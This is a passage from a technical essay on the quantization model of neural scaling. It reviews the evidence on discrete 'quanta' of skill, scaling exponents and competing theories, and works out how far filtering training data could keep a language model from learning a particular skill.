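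Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable common reason. One consisted of line breaks. Another contained the next items of numerical sequences, where the numbers differed but the rule was the same. On a 33-million-parameter model of simple children's stories, the groups included the word "time" after "Once upon a", commas after phrases such as "One day", and nouns that the story had already mentioned.

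The clustering results show that a small model's predictions have some structure that gradients can reveal. They are weak evidence that the structure is discrete, because spectral clustering returns 400 groups whether or not the model has 400 distinct skills. The method also puts each token in exactly one group, which Michaud and colleagues call a "likely unrealistic" assumption. The analysis includes only tokens that the model already predicts well, which they chose partly because such tokens are more likely to be monogenic, so it leaves out the tokens that make up most of the loss. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* says that the resulting clusters often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

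The sizes of the groups allow a more quantitative test. If the groups are quanta and $\alpha$ is 0.083, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of −1.08. Since nobody knows the right number of groups, Michaud and colleagues drew the plot for many values. The outer edge of the resulting set of curves had a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

After testing the method on problems with known answers, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the slope. On multitask sparse parity, the method gave about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. On simulated gradients, with enough noise to make the curves look like Pythia's, the estimates were off by about 0.2. An uncertainty of 0.2 makes the measured slope of −1.24 compatible with −1.08, but also with any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. For a skill whose rank is one hundredth of the frontier's,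 the filter condition derived earlier would then allow a retained fraction of 0.8 per cent at $\alpha = 0.04$ and 0.13 per cent at $\alpha = 0.44$. The parity estimate was also too shallow by 0.3, and if the method has the same bias on text, the true slope is steeper than −1.24.

### Scoring rules and random seeds

Much of the interest in sudden abilities came from benchmark scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers, which can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time passes about 0.1 per cent of such tests. At 80 per cent per token it passes 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it passes 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it passes 90 per cent.

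This objection applies less to the quantization model than to benchmark studies, because the model concerns the loss on single tokens, which gives credit for partial progress. Sudden gains can also appear in the loss itself. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers (the standard language model design) on ten algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a graph. For each computing budget, they searched over model sizes and training settings and kept the run with the lowest loss. On six of the ten tasks, the loss barely changed over a wide range of budgets and then fell quickly.

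These tasks have exact procedures, though, which makes them more like parity than ordinary text. In one task, finding the stretch of a number list with the largest sum, the two phases were absent on lists of eight numbers and appeared only on longer ones. This is expected if suddenness depends on how many things a network has to get right at once. On ordinary text, the Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, which fits Schaeffer's view at least as well as the quantization model.

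Two training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters can give different losses on the same token, so among 10 million tokens some will appear to drop sharply by luck. Michaud and colleagues raised this problem themselves and suggested training several runs, or seeds, at each model size to see whether the average loss on a token still drops in one step. In 2026 Michaud ran a check with several seeds of the 160-million-parameter model. Such a check measures how much a token's loss varies between runs, and therefore how large a drop must be to be unlikely to come from chance. It can't show that the average falls in one step, because that also requires several seeds at the neighbouring sizes.

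### Progress while the loss is flat

A network can keep changing while its loss is flat. Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed this in 2022 for sparse parity, the problem used for each subtask in the toy experiment. Their measure of progress, computed from the network's weights, improved throughout training, including the period when the network's answers were no better than before.

Naidu and colleagues found something similar in their algorithmic tasks. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal activations, to look for the intermediate results of textbook algorithms, such as the carry bits in addition. The probes could read several of these "quiet features" well before the loss fell.

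Naidu and colleagues then deleted the features to see whether the network used them. In 16-bit addition, deleting the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. In breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, deleting the queue of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13, while deleting a random direction raised it only to 0.005. But deleting another feature, the next bit of the first number, had no effect in 16-bit addition and raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss fell, for reasons the paper did not investigate.

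This is awkward for QH2, which orders quanta by how much they lower the loss, because learning a quiet feature barely lowers it. A defender can say that the carry bits and everything else needed for addition form a single quantum, which the network assembles while the loss barely changes. In that case, "learned or not learned" describes the network's answers and not its internal state. This matters for filtering, because a model that fails every test of a skill could already have learned most of what the skill requires and might need little further training to acquire it.

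The sharpness of a transition may also be a matter of degree. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, showed that when training starts from very small weights, many kinds of network layer follow nearly the same simplified equations. In the cases they can solve exactly, each feature grows along an S-shaped curve. A feature with growth rate $r$ that starts at a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its final strength reaches half strength after a time of about

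$$t \approx \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about $4.4/r$ whatever the value of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at one ten-thousandth, the halfway point comes at $9.2/r$, so the "sudden" rise takes nearly half as long as the wait to reach that point. The wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ would have to be around $10^{-19}$ for the wait to be ten times as long as the rise, and the rise becomes a true step only in the limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. If the features' growth rates and strengths follow power laws, their overlapping rises add up to a power law in training time.

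The solvable cases use a squared-error loss and specially structured data, so they differ greatly from language models. They do show that ordinary smooth training can produce plateaus and drops in the loss from features with no indivisible core. Filtering out examples of such a feature would slow its growth without necessarily stopping it.

### The scaling exponents

The theory predicts that the scaling exponents for data and parameters satisfy $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, and some early measurements supported this. The 2022 Chinchilla study of language model training found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. From the parameter exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is a little closer to the measured 0.28 than the 0.34 that theories with equal exponents would predict.

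Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-fitted the Chinchilla results in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. This conflicts with the quantization model, which does not allow the data exponent to exceed the parameter exponent for any value of $\alpha$. Liu's essay *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* fitted the same reconstructed data with separate terms for a model's width and depth. It found a data exponent of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.01, which is between those of the other two fits.

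| Fit | $\alpha_N$ | Predicted $\alpha_D$ | Measured $\alpha_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 re-fit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, separate width and depth | about 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The measured Pythia figure is for training steps, which have the same predicted exponent as data. It is below the prediction, and the other three figures are above it.

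The loss floor probably explains the difference. Liu points out that early scaling studies implicitly assumed a floor of zero, which biases the exponents. Michaud and colleagues compare their 0.083 with the 0.076 from one of those studies, so their figure probably has the same bias. Fits that allow a nonzero floor give exponents about four times as large, and Liu's fit of this kind to the Pythia training runs gave an exponent for training time near one third. The fitted exponent for the same family of models is therefore below the prediction without a floor and above it with one.

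The choice of floor also affects the filter thresholds a developer should expect. If $\alpha$ for natural text is nearer 0.34 than 0.083, the thresholds are close to those in the $\alpha = 0.4$ column of the earlier table, the stricter ones. The expected slope for the gradient groups also changes, from −1.08 to −1.34. The measured slope of −1.24 lies between these and is only slightly closer to −1.34, so the clustering result can't help to choose between the two values of $\alpha$.

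### Theories that do without skills

Several theories produce power laws without any skills at all. The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues from the statistics of text is one of them. An older one, by Sharma and Kaplan, treats learning as the approximation of a smooth function. Suppose that the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions (a manifold), and that a network with $N$ parameters divides it into about $N$ patches and fits a flat piece to each. A patch then has a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. The error of a flat piece on a curved surface grows with the square of the width, and the squared error grows with its fourth power, so

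$$L - L_\infty \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

An exponent of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions and an exponent of 0.083 to about 48. In this account, adding parameters makes all the patches smaller and every prediction slightly better, so no particular ability switches on at a specific number of parameters.

Liu's theory assumes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The overlapping features interfere with each other, which adds a loss proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. Successive layers act like repeated noisy estimates whose errors average out, which adds a loss proportional to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the depth. The number of parameters $N$ grows as $m^2\ell$, and in the best shape width and depth grow together, so the loss from these two terms falls as $N^{-1/3}$. The third term comes from training. Predicting a token with near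 certainty requires ever larger outputs, and the gradients shrink as the outputs grow, so this term falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The sum of the three terms fits the roughly 200 Chinchilla runs with the lowest loss to within 0.4 per cent on average, and the derivation does not require a power law in the data.

Liu accepts that a model can learn the most frequent features first and run out of room for the rest, but only if it is linear, or effectively linear, and trained with a squared-error loss. Such a model is like a basket that holds a limited number of bricks. On this view, a language model is more like a bottle of compressed gases, which are all in the bottle at once, with a valve that limits how fast they enter. If that is right, there is no frontier between learned and unlearned skills. A small model would have a poor version of every skill, and leaving one skill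 out would give all the others slightly more room.

The rival theories are not much better supported than the quantization model. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the data exponent to the statistics of the text, while Liu attributes it to the architecture and says it is insensitive to such details, yet both match measured curves.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, combines the quanta and the manifold in one model of the data. The model uses percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. Below a critical threshold, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and Brill identifies these clusters with quanta. Above it, one connected structure dominates, and the network learns by approximating a manifold. Both regimes lead to power-law scaling. Brill tested the model on regression problems generated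 from percolation simulations, so it remains unknown which side of the threshold language falls on. A skill that forms its own cluster would be a plausible target for removal, but a skill that is a region of a single connected surface would have no natural boundary separating it from the rest.

### Separating the steps within one token

If most tokens are polygenic, the way to find the quanta is to split up the loss on each token. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did this by direction in parameter space. At regular points in training they found the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. For a direction $b$ and a token $x$, they then estimated how much of the change in the token's loss came from the parameters' movement along $b$, which to a first approximation is

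$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla_\theta L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters. They added a correction for curvature, summed the changes over training to get one curve per token and direction, and grouped tokens with similar curves. A token can belong to a different group for each direction, so unlike gradient clustering, the method doesn't assume that each token uses a single skill.

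The first test used a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Computing each digit of the answer is a separate skill, and so is carrying a one from the previous column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits but did not isolate carrying. Only 51 per cent of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent after the split by direction. About 36 per cent of the groups from the split by direction had their breakthrough after the mean loss had flattened out, but none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

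In a 40-million-parameter model of English Wikipedia, Kangaslahti and colleagues kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group of predictions with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They conclude that a breakthrough suggests a naturally discrete category, which a model knows or doesn't know "with little middle ground".

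That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, but every curve has such a moment, so the definition does not test whether the change was abrupt. The carrying result is more convincing because a method with no labels recovered a recognisable skill that was hidden in the ordinary loss. However, the result comes from a small model on an arithmetic task, and the method is hard to apply to large models because it needs frequent snapshots of training and curvature calculations that take a lot of computation.

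In the Wikipedia results, the loss on some groups of samples rose as the loss on others fell. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that restate the noun before them changed in the opposite way to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, and the falls were generally larger than the rises. In the basic theory, learning a quantum lowers the loss on some samples and doesn't affect the rest. If learning one skill can make a model slightly worse at another, removing the first might slightly improve the second.

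Minniti and colleagues tried to rebuild a network from its quanta. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to write out digits as English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". From the training history they extracted 13 candidate units, each either on or off for a given prediction. Three units gained nearly all their strength at the very start of training, and the others appeared in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500. A model built from these units had 36 per cent of the original's parameters and chose the same next word 84.7 per cent of the time.

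The procedure did not force the units to arrive in steps, so their timing is evidence for discrete skills, but their on-off behaviour is not, because the method imposes it. Number naming also follows a short, known set of rules, and Minniti and colleagues say that on less structured tasks one would have to check whether different training runs give the same units. Nobody has yet done a comparable reconstruction for a model of ordinary text, although researchers use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to look for separate parts in the activations and weights of larger networks.

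### The weak quanta hypothesis

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. Michaud later stated that no clean experiment could falsify the full hypothesis. The difficulty is that the hypothesis fits both abrupt and smooth learning. A single drop in the loss on a token can be attributed to one skill (a monogenic token) and a smooth decline to many skills (a polygenic token), because enough small steps can add up to any falling curve.

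Michaud also proposed a less demanding claim, the "weak quanta hypothesis". A developer who wants to remove a skill doesn't need the full hypothesis to be true, only for that skill to be discrete. One could test this by training small models on datasets with increasing numbers of examples of the skill, using several seeds for each dataset, and checking whether the average loss on the skill drops at some threshold or declines steadily.

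If the loss on a skill drops at a threshold number of examples, the calculations for independent skills apply, and a filter that keeps the number of examples well below the threshold leaves the model without the skill. The quiet features are still a reason for caution, since the model may have learned some parts of the skill.

If the loss declines steadily, a filter only weakens the skill. Suppose that the loss on the skill, measured from its floor, is inversely proportional to the number of relevant examples raised to the power 0.30, Liu's exponent for text as a whole. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the examples would leave that loss about four times as high as in an unfiltered model. The delay calculated earlier would still hold if the model learns the skill only from those examples, so the filtered model would need 100 times as much data to reach any given level. Some of the skill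 would remain unless the filter removed every example, so the developer would have to decide how weak a version is acceptable.

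## Tasks that draw on several skills at once

The calculations for independent skills assume that each prediction relies on a single quantum, but most tokens in the Pythia experiments seem to rely on several. When a task uses several quanta, the effect of removing one depends on how the task combines them and on which other tasks use it. Calculations below that cite no source are new extensions of the 2023 equations.

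### Additive and conjunctive tasks

In an additive task, each quantum lowers the loss by some amount whether or not the network has the others. Predicting the next word of a news report is probably additive, since grammar and knowledge of the subject each help a little. In a conjunctive task, the network needs every quantum, so lacking one is as bad as lacking all of them. The terms come from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes a group's result in that classification as the sum of its members' contributions on an additive task, and as the result of its weakest member on a conjunctive task.

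Suppose ten equally useful quanta together reduce a task's loss from 3.1 to 0.1 nats. If the task is additive, each quantum lowers the loss by 0.3 nats, so removing one raises the loss to 0.4 and preserves 90 per cent of the gain. If the task is conjunctive, removing any one returns the loss to 3.1. Adding one quantum gives a tenth of the gain in the additive case, but nothing in the conjunctive case unless the network already has the other nine.

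Steiner's scheme also includes disjunctive tasks, where the group does as well as its best member. A task is disjunctive for a network when either of two methods is enough, for example when the network can either recall the product of two small numbers or calculate it. If a developer removes one method, the answers won't change.

The scaling derivation barely changes for additive tasks. The mean loss is still a sum over quanta weighted by $p_k$, except that the $p_k$ now add up to the average number of quanta per sample instead of one. Conjunctive tasks change the derivation more, because a model can do such a task only once it has learned all of the task's quanta. The loss curve therefore depends on which quanta occur together as well as on how common each one is. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart,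 2025) analyses a related case, text generated by layers of grammar rules whose frequencies follow a power law. The rule frequencies determine the exponent of the learning curve when the task is to classify the text, but affect only the curve's local details when the task is to predict the next token.

### A two-part task in a trained network

Real tasks can fall between the two types. Minniti and colleagues built 32 tasks that each combine a private part with a shared part. The private part is the value of a single bit that only that task uses. The shared part is the parity of three bits. There are four such parities, each shared by eight tasks. The answer is 0 if both parts equal 1, and 1 otherwise.

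| Parts the network knows | Lowest possible loss | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| One | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| Both | 0 bits | 100% |

The answer is 1 three times out of four, so a network that knows neither part can do no better than give it a probability of 75 per cent. A network that knows one part is certain of the answer whenever that part is 0, and has to guess whenever it is 1. Its loss is therefore zero half the time and one bit the other half. (The losses in the table are from Minniti and colleagues, and the accuracies follow from the same reasoning.)

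The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and its loss on the tracked task followed this staircase pattern. It learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for roughly 10,000 steps and fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity, whose measured strength passed 80 per cent at step 12,550. At its best checkpoint, the network solved all 32 tasks.

How much each part lowers the loss here depends on what the network already has. Whichever part comes first lowers the loss by 0.31 bits, and the other then lowers it by 0.5 bits. Removing either part from the finished network should raise the loss back to 0.5 bits, leaving 38 per cent of the original gain.

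The design used by Minniti and colleagues implies what deletion should do, though they did not test it. Removing a private bit should return one task to half a bit. Removing one shared parity should do the same to eight tasks, and removing all four would affect all 32. This assumes that the network computes each shared parity once and reuses it. Minniti and colleagues caution that the losses do not establish this, and a network with eight separate copies of a parity would produce the same staircase. A deletion experiment could distinguish the two cases, because deleting one of the separate copies would harm only one task.

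### Shared and private quanta

A shared quantum is used by many tasks, and a private quantum by only one. A quantum's use frequency adds up across tasks, so shared quanta tend to be near the top of the Q Sequence.

Suppose that eight tasks each make up one sample in 1,000, and that each needs one private quantum and one quantum shared by all eight. The shared quantum helps on one sample in 125. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it would rank about 14th, compared with about 62nd for a private one, and a network could learn it from an eighth as much data. It is also much harder to filter out. For a network with a frontier of 1,000, removing 98 per cent of one task's samples keeps out that task's private quantum. Removing all of them would take away only an eighth of the samples that use the shared quantum. To keep the shared quantum out, the filter would have to remove about 99.7 per cent of the samples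 for all eight tasks.

In the parity experiment, by contrast, the network learned the shared skill later, even though more samples used it. Every sample from the tracked task and seven others used the shared parity, but the network took about 17 times as many steps to learn it as to learn the tracked task's private bit, because finding three relevant bits is much harder than finding one. So the rule that shared quanta come early holds only among quanta of similar difficulty. A hard shared quantum could be close to the frontier, and a filter that removed some of its examples to target one task could also take away the model's ability to do several others.

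### The comparison with genetics

Michaud and colleagues took the words "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics. Cystic fibrosis is monogenic because it depends on a single gene, while height is polygenic because thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little. A quantum shared by several tasks resembles a pleiotropic gene, which affects many traits. The cystic fibrosis gene is an example, since a fault in it damages the lungs and pancreas and makes sweat saltier. Similarly, even when a task needs only one quantum, removing that quantum may harm other tasks.

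Quanta differ from genes in ways that matter for removal. An organism inherits its genes all at once, regardless of how many traits each one affects, but a network learns a quantum only if that quantum helps on enough training samples. Filtering data therefore has no close genetic counterpart. Removing a quantum from a trained network is more like disabling a gene, but the network can learn the quantum again if training continues.

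"Polygenic" also does not distinguish additive tasks from conjunctive ones. Michaud and colleagues use it mainly for tokens that benefit from several quanta additively, much as many genetic variants each contribute to height. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on another, and the two-part parity tasks are closer to that. Finally, nobody has a list of the quanta in a language model, whereas biologists can list the genes in a genome.

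### The condition for clean exclusion

Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from learning one conjunctive task. The task makes up a share $w$ of the samples, and the filter lets through a fraction $f$ of them. Let $e_q$ be the share of samples on which other tasks use quantum $q$. After filtering, the training set still contains a share $f w + e_q$ that uses $q$, and the network fails to learn it only if

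$$f w + e_q < p_n = \frac{\tau}{D}.$$

If $e_q$ is already above $p_n$, no filter aimed at the task can work, because the network learns the quantum from other text. Clean exclusion therefore requires that **the task needs at least one quantum that is rare elsewhere**, with $e_q < p_n$. The filter must then satisfy

$$f < \frac{p_n - e_q}{w}.$$

Suppose a task makes up one sample in 5,000 and the frontier is at the usual 1,000 quanta, where $p_n$ is about one in 49,000. If no other task uses the quantum, the filter can let through 10 per cent of the task's samples and the model still won't learn it. If other tasks use the quantum on one sample in 100,000, the limit is 5 per cent. If they use it on one sample in 40,000, the model learns it even if the filter removes all of the task's samples.

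The same condition limits the side effects. Going without $q$ raises the other tasks' mean loss by at most $\Delta e_q$, which is less than $\Delta/50{,}000$ when $e_q$ is below $p_n$. But the condition becomes harder to meet as training sets grow, since $p_n$ is inversely proportional to $D$. In this example, a quantum that other tasks use on one sample in 100,000 is rare enough, and would no longer be if the training set more than doubled.

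Additive tasks are harder to exclude by filtering. If three of a task's ten equal quanta are private, even the best filter removes only 30 per cent of the gain, because the model learns the other seven quanta from other data.

All this assumes that a network that has learned the parts can combine them without having seen them together. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this on diffusion models, which generate images. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The training set had examples of each attribute but no small blue triangles, nor any image that differed from one in only a single attribute. The model still learned to draw small blue triangles around the 40th pass through the data, once it had learned to change the colour.

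Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 0 to 300 for two kinds of object. The model learned to change colours after about 10 examples, but to change shapes only above a threshold. They conclude that a filter for harmful content may not need to be perfect, so long as what gets through stays below the threshold. This agrees with the data threshold in the quantization model, though the evidence comes from very simple pictures. A test on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the order of learning.

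In one variant of the experiment, a particular attribute value appeared in training only on triangles, and the model then drew triangles even when asked for a circle. Abilities that always occur together in the data may form a single quantum, in which case a developer can't remove one and keep the other.

Okawa and colleagues add a simple model of timing. If a network has a chance $p$ of learning each ability at every step, it has learned all $n$ abilities that a task needs by step $t$ with probability

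$$P(n) = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, it takes 230 steps to reach a 90 per cent chance of having one ability, 454 steps for ten and 683 for a hundred. Needing a hundred abilities instead of one therefore only about triples the wait. If a filter makes one of the ten abilities ten times slower to learn, the whole task takes about 2,300 steps, or five times as long as before. The increase is less than tenfold because part of the original wait was for the other nine abilities.

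In the model of *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a network can combine two skills only if they have occurred together in the training text through enough distinct pairs of concepts, and more advanced skills need more pairs. If language models work like this, a developer could teach both skills and prevent their combination by filtering out only the text that joins them. The diffusion results are evidence against this model for simple visual attributes. For language, the main theoretical argument against it is a 2023 theory of skill combinations.

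### Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that all text calls for several skills. Each piece of text, between a paragraph and a few pages long, needs $k$ skills drawn at random from a very large set. One example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader must resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councilmen and demonstrations.

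Understanding is measured with multiple-choice questions about each text. A model's competence on a skill is the fraction of the texts using that skill on which it answers correctly, so competence can be partial. A wrong answer counts against all $k$ skills the text uses, even if the model is weak on only one. In effect, the scoring treats every text as a task that requires all of its skills.

The theory takes scaling laws as given. Under these laws, making both the model and the training set ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss, the part that a perfect model could avoid. Arora and Goyal show that the larger model is as competent on pairs of skills as the smaller one was on single skills.

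1. The model makes mistakes on some small fraction of texts. Because skills are spread over texts at random, these mistakes can't pile up on more than a small fraction of the skills, whichever texts they fall on.
2. Join the texts in twos. If the error rate per text has halved, the error rate per joined text is no higher than the old rate per single text.
3. Each joined text uses $2k$ random skills, which is the same as $k$ random pairs. The reasoning in step 1 now applies to pairs.

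Another tenfold increase gives the same competence on groups of four skills, and a third tenfold increase gives it on groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ groups of eight, far more than the tokens in any training set, so a model that is competent on most of them must be handling combinations it has never seen.

Arora and Goyal do not consider a model that lacks one skill entirely, but their set-up can be applied to one. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common skills and each text needs eight. A model without one of them fails on 0.08 per cent of texts. Its competence on any other skill drops by only about 0.07 percentage points, because about 0.07 per cent of the texts that need that skill also need the missing one. Its competence on the missing skill, and on every group that includes it, is zero. The theorem cannot be used to detect this gap, since it bounds the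 errors for all but a small fraction of skills and doesn't identify the exceptions.

The estimate of 0.07 points assumes that skills mix at random, which is the least realistic part of the theory. Text that requires balancing a chemical equation probably requires other chemistry skills too. Arora and Goyal allow for separate collections of text, such as science or newspapers, but skills still mix at random within each collection. If some skills occur together more often than random mixing would produce, losing one of them reduces performance more on the skills it usually appears with and less on the others.

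Random mixing also means that no skill belongs to a single kind of text, so a filter has to find the skill wherever it occurs. This assumption is probably more realistic for procedures than for facts. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on the framework, counts only procedures such as arithmetic as skills, while the quantization model also counts retrieving a fact as a quantum. Arithmetic helps with many tasks, but the boiling point of an obscure compound helps with few, so the quanta that only a specialised ability uses may well be mostly facts. A filter could keep those facts from the model, but a user who has them could supply them in the prompt.

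### When accuracy and loss disagree

The scoring effect that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described for benchmarks also applies to removing a skill. Suppose that an answer in the additive task with ten quanta is ten tokens long and that every token draws on all ten quanta. Removing one quantum leaves 90 per cent of the ability as measured by the loss, but cuts the chance of a fully correct answer from 37 to 1.8 per cent.

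Okawa and colleagues saw the same effect during training. They scored each generated image once by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right, and again by scoring each attribute separately and adding the results. The additive score rose smoothly, while the multiplicative score jumped. If shape and size are certain to be right and colour is at chance, the average of the three is 83 per cent and the product is 50 per cent.

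Accuracy is less sensitive than loss in the two-part parity tasks. Removing one part from a finished network lowers its accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, the same as a network that has learned nothing, but the loss shows that the other part is still there. In other cases, accuracy may not change at all. If removal lowers the probability of the right answer on a two-choice question from 99 to 60 per cent, the model still picks the right answer, but its loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 nats.

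A missing quantum can have little effect on the mean loss, even on text about the relevant subject. If five tokens in a 500-token chemistry text need the missing quantum and the loss on each rises by 2 nats, the mean loss on that text rises by only 0.02 nats. The model might still fail every question that depends on those tokens.

The loss on the separate parts of a task is a better measure of how close a model is to having the whole ability than accuracy on the full task, which better measures what the model can do now. If a task requires ten quanta together, a network with nine of them scores no better than a network with none. But about $\tau$ new examples of the missing quantum would restore the first network's ability, while the second would have to learn all ten quanta.

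## Skills that must be learned before other skills

All the calculations so far assume that a network can learn its quanta in any order, so only frequency determines when it learns each one. That is hard to believe for long multiplication, which relies on addition. If some skills depend on others, removing one can delay those that depend on it, and adding one early may fail if the network lacks its prerequisites. The size of these effects depends on how much harder a skill is to learn without its prerequisites, which in experiments so far ranges from slightly harder to practically impossible.

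### Learning time as difficulty over frequency

Minniti and colleagues replace the frequency order with the $\kappa/p$ rule mentioned earlier, which also counts difficulty. To derive it, suppose a network lacks quantum $q$, which a share $p_q$ of the samples need, and that moving the parameters in a certain direction would build it. On a sample that needs $q$, the gradient pushes the network in that direction by $s_q$ on average, while the other samples push it neither way. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each training step then makes progress of about $\eta\,p_q s_q$. If the network has to cover a distance $d_q$ before the quantum works reliably, learning it takes a time

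$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q s_q} \;\propto\; \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}.$$

This $\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity. It is large when the network is far from having learned the skill or when the gradient points only weakly in the right direction, and both change as the network learns other things. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing $x^8$. A network would struggle to learn this function directly, even if every sample required it, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row.

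If $\kappa$ were the same for every quantum and never changed, the rule would reduce to ordering quanta by frequency. The 64 separate parity tasks described earlier come close to this case, and their rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. The correlation was weaker in all four repeat runs, at −0.77 and −0.71 with new starting parameters and −0.71 and −0.63 with the frequencies assigned to different tasks. Frequency is therefore a decent guide to the order in which a network learns equally difficult skills, but individual skills can be learned much earlier or later than expected from their frequency.

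The role of difficulty is harder to test, because nobody can measure $\kappa$ directly. For the network that writes out numbers as words, Minniti and colleagues used the effective number of parameter groups that took part in learning each unit as a stand-in. Frequency divided by this number had a rank correlation of −0.74 to −0.78 with learning time. All of these figures come from one training run, and they treat them as a consistency check.

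### Prerequisites as a partial order

In this framework, quantum $r$ is a prerequisite of quantum $q$ if, on the route that training takes, the network cannot acquire $q$ before $r$. We call $r$ the parent and $q$ the child, and a quantum with no children is a leaf. The relation is only a partial order, since many pairs have no fixed order. For example, a network may have to learn addition before multiplication, but it can learn French spelling before or after either. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes that different language models follow much the same partial order in pretraining.

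A network can learn only those quanta whose prerequisites it already has. Minniti and colleagues call these candidates the frontier, and do not use the word for the rank $n$ of the last quantum learned. The network next learns the candidate with the largest $p/\kappa$, and learning it may add new candidates to the frontier.

A structure like this could explain why use frequencies follow a power law in the first place. Suppose the quanta form a tree in which each has $\rho$ children, and the frequency falls by a factor $\beta$ from one level to the next. The number of quanta down to depth $d$ grows as $\rho^d$ while their frequency falls as $\beta^{-d}$, so frequency against rank is a power law with

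$$\alpha + 1 = \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln\rho}.$$

In language, the top of the tree might hold a few routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, and the lower levels might hold many specialised ones, such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop.

The tree makes parent quanta hard to filter out, although Minniti and colleagues don't discuss this. In one of their versions, each quantum has two children and $\beta$ is about 2.3. The two children and everything below them then account for 87 per cent of the samples that use the parent, and these would remain even if a filter removed every sample that tests the parent directly. The remaining samples teach the parent if knowing it lowers the loss a little even without the child's own part, but not if the task gives no partial credit, as with parity.

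### When the child comes first

The strict definition of a prerequisite is too strict for the networks that Minniti and colleagues trained. They built a set of tasks with two levels. Each parent task asks for the parity of two bits. Each child task combines the parity of its own two bits with the parent's answer, giving 0 if both values are 1 and 1 otherwise. They varied how often the child tasks came up relative to the parents, and at each setting they trained three networks with 32 child tasks each.

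| Frequency of child relative to parent | Children that networks learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

When child and parent tasks were about equally common, the networks learned every parent first. When children were five times as common, the networks learned most of them without first learning the parent. Consistent with this, at a ratio of 5, a reconstruction of the loss curves that treated each task as a separate quantum had a median error of 0.070 bits, compared with 0.136 bits for one in which children depended on their parents.

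The $\kappa/p$ rule explains the switch. A child is learned before its parent if the factor by which it is more common exceeds the factor by which it is harder to learn directly. The switch happened when the child was between 2 and 5 times as common as its parent, so learning the child directly was probably only a few times harder than learning the parent. This estimate is new and ignores everything else that affects timing. In another set of 60 tasks with more levels, each extra level of depth added only 14 per cent to the learning time after accounting for frequency. Minniti and colleagues describe this as a soft cost and not a strict prerequisite.

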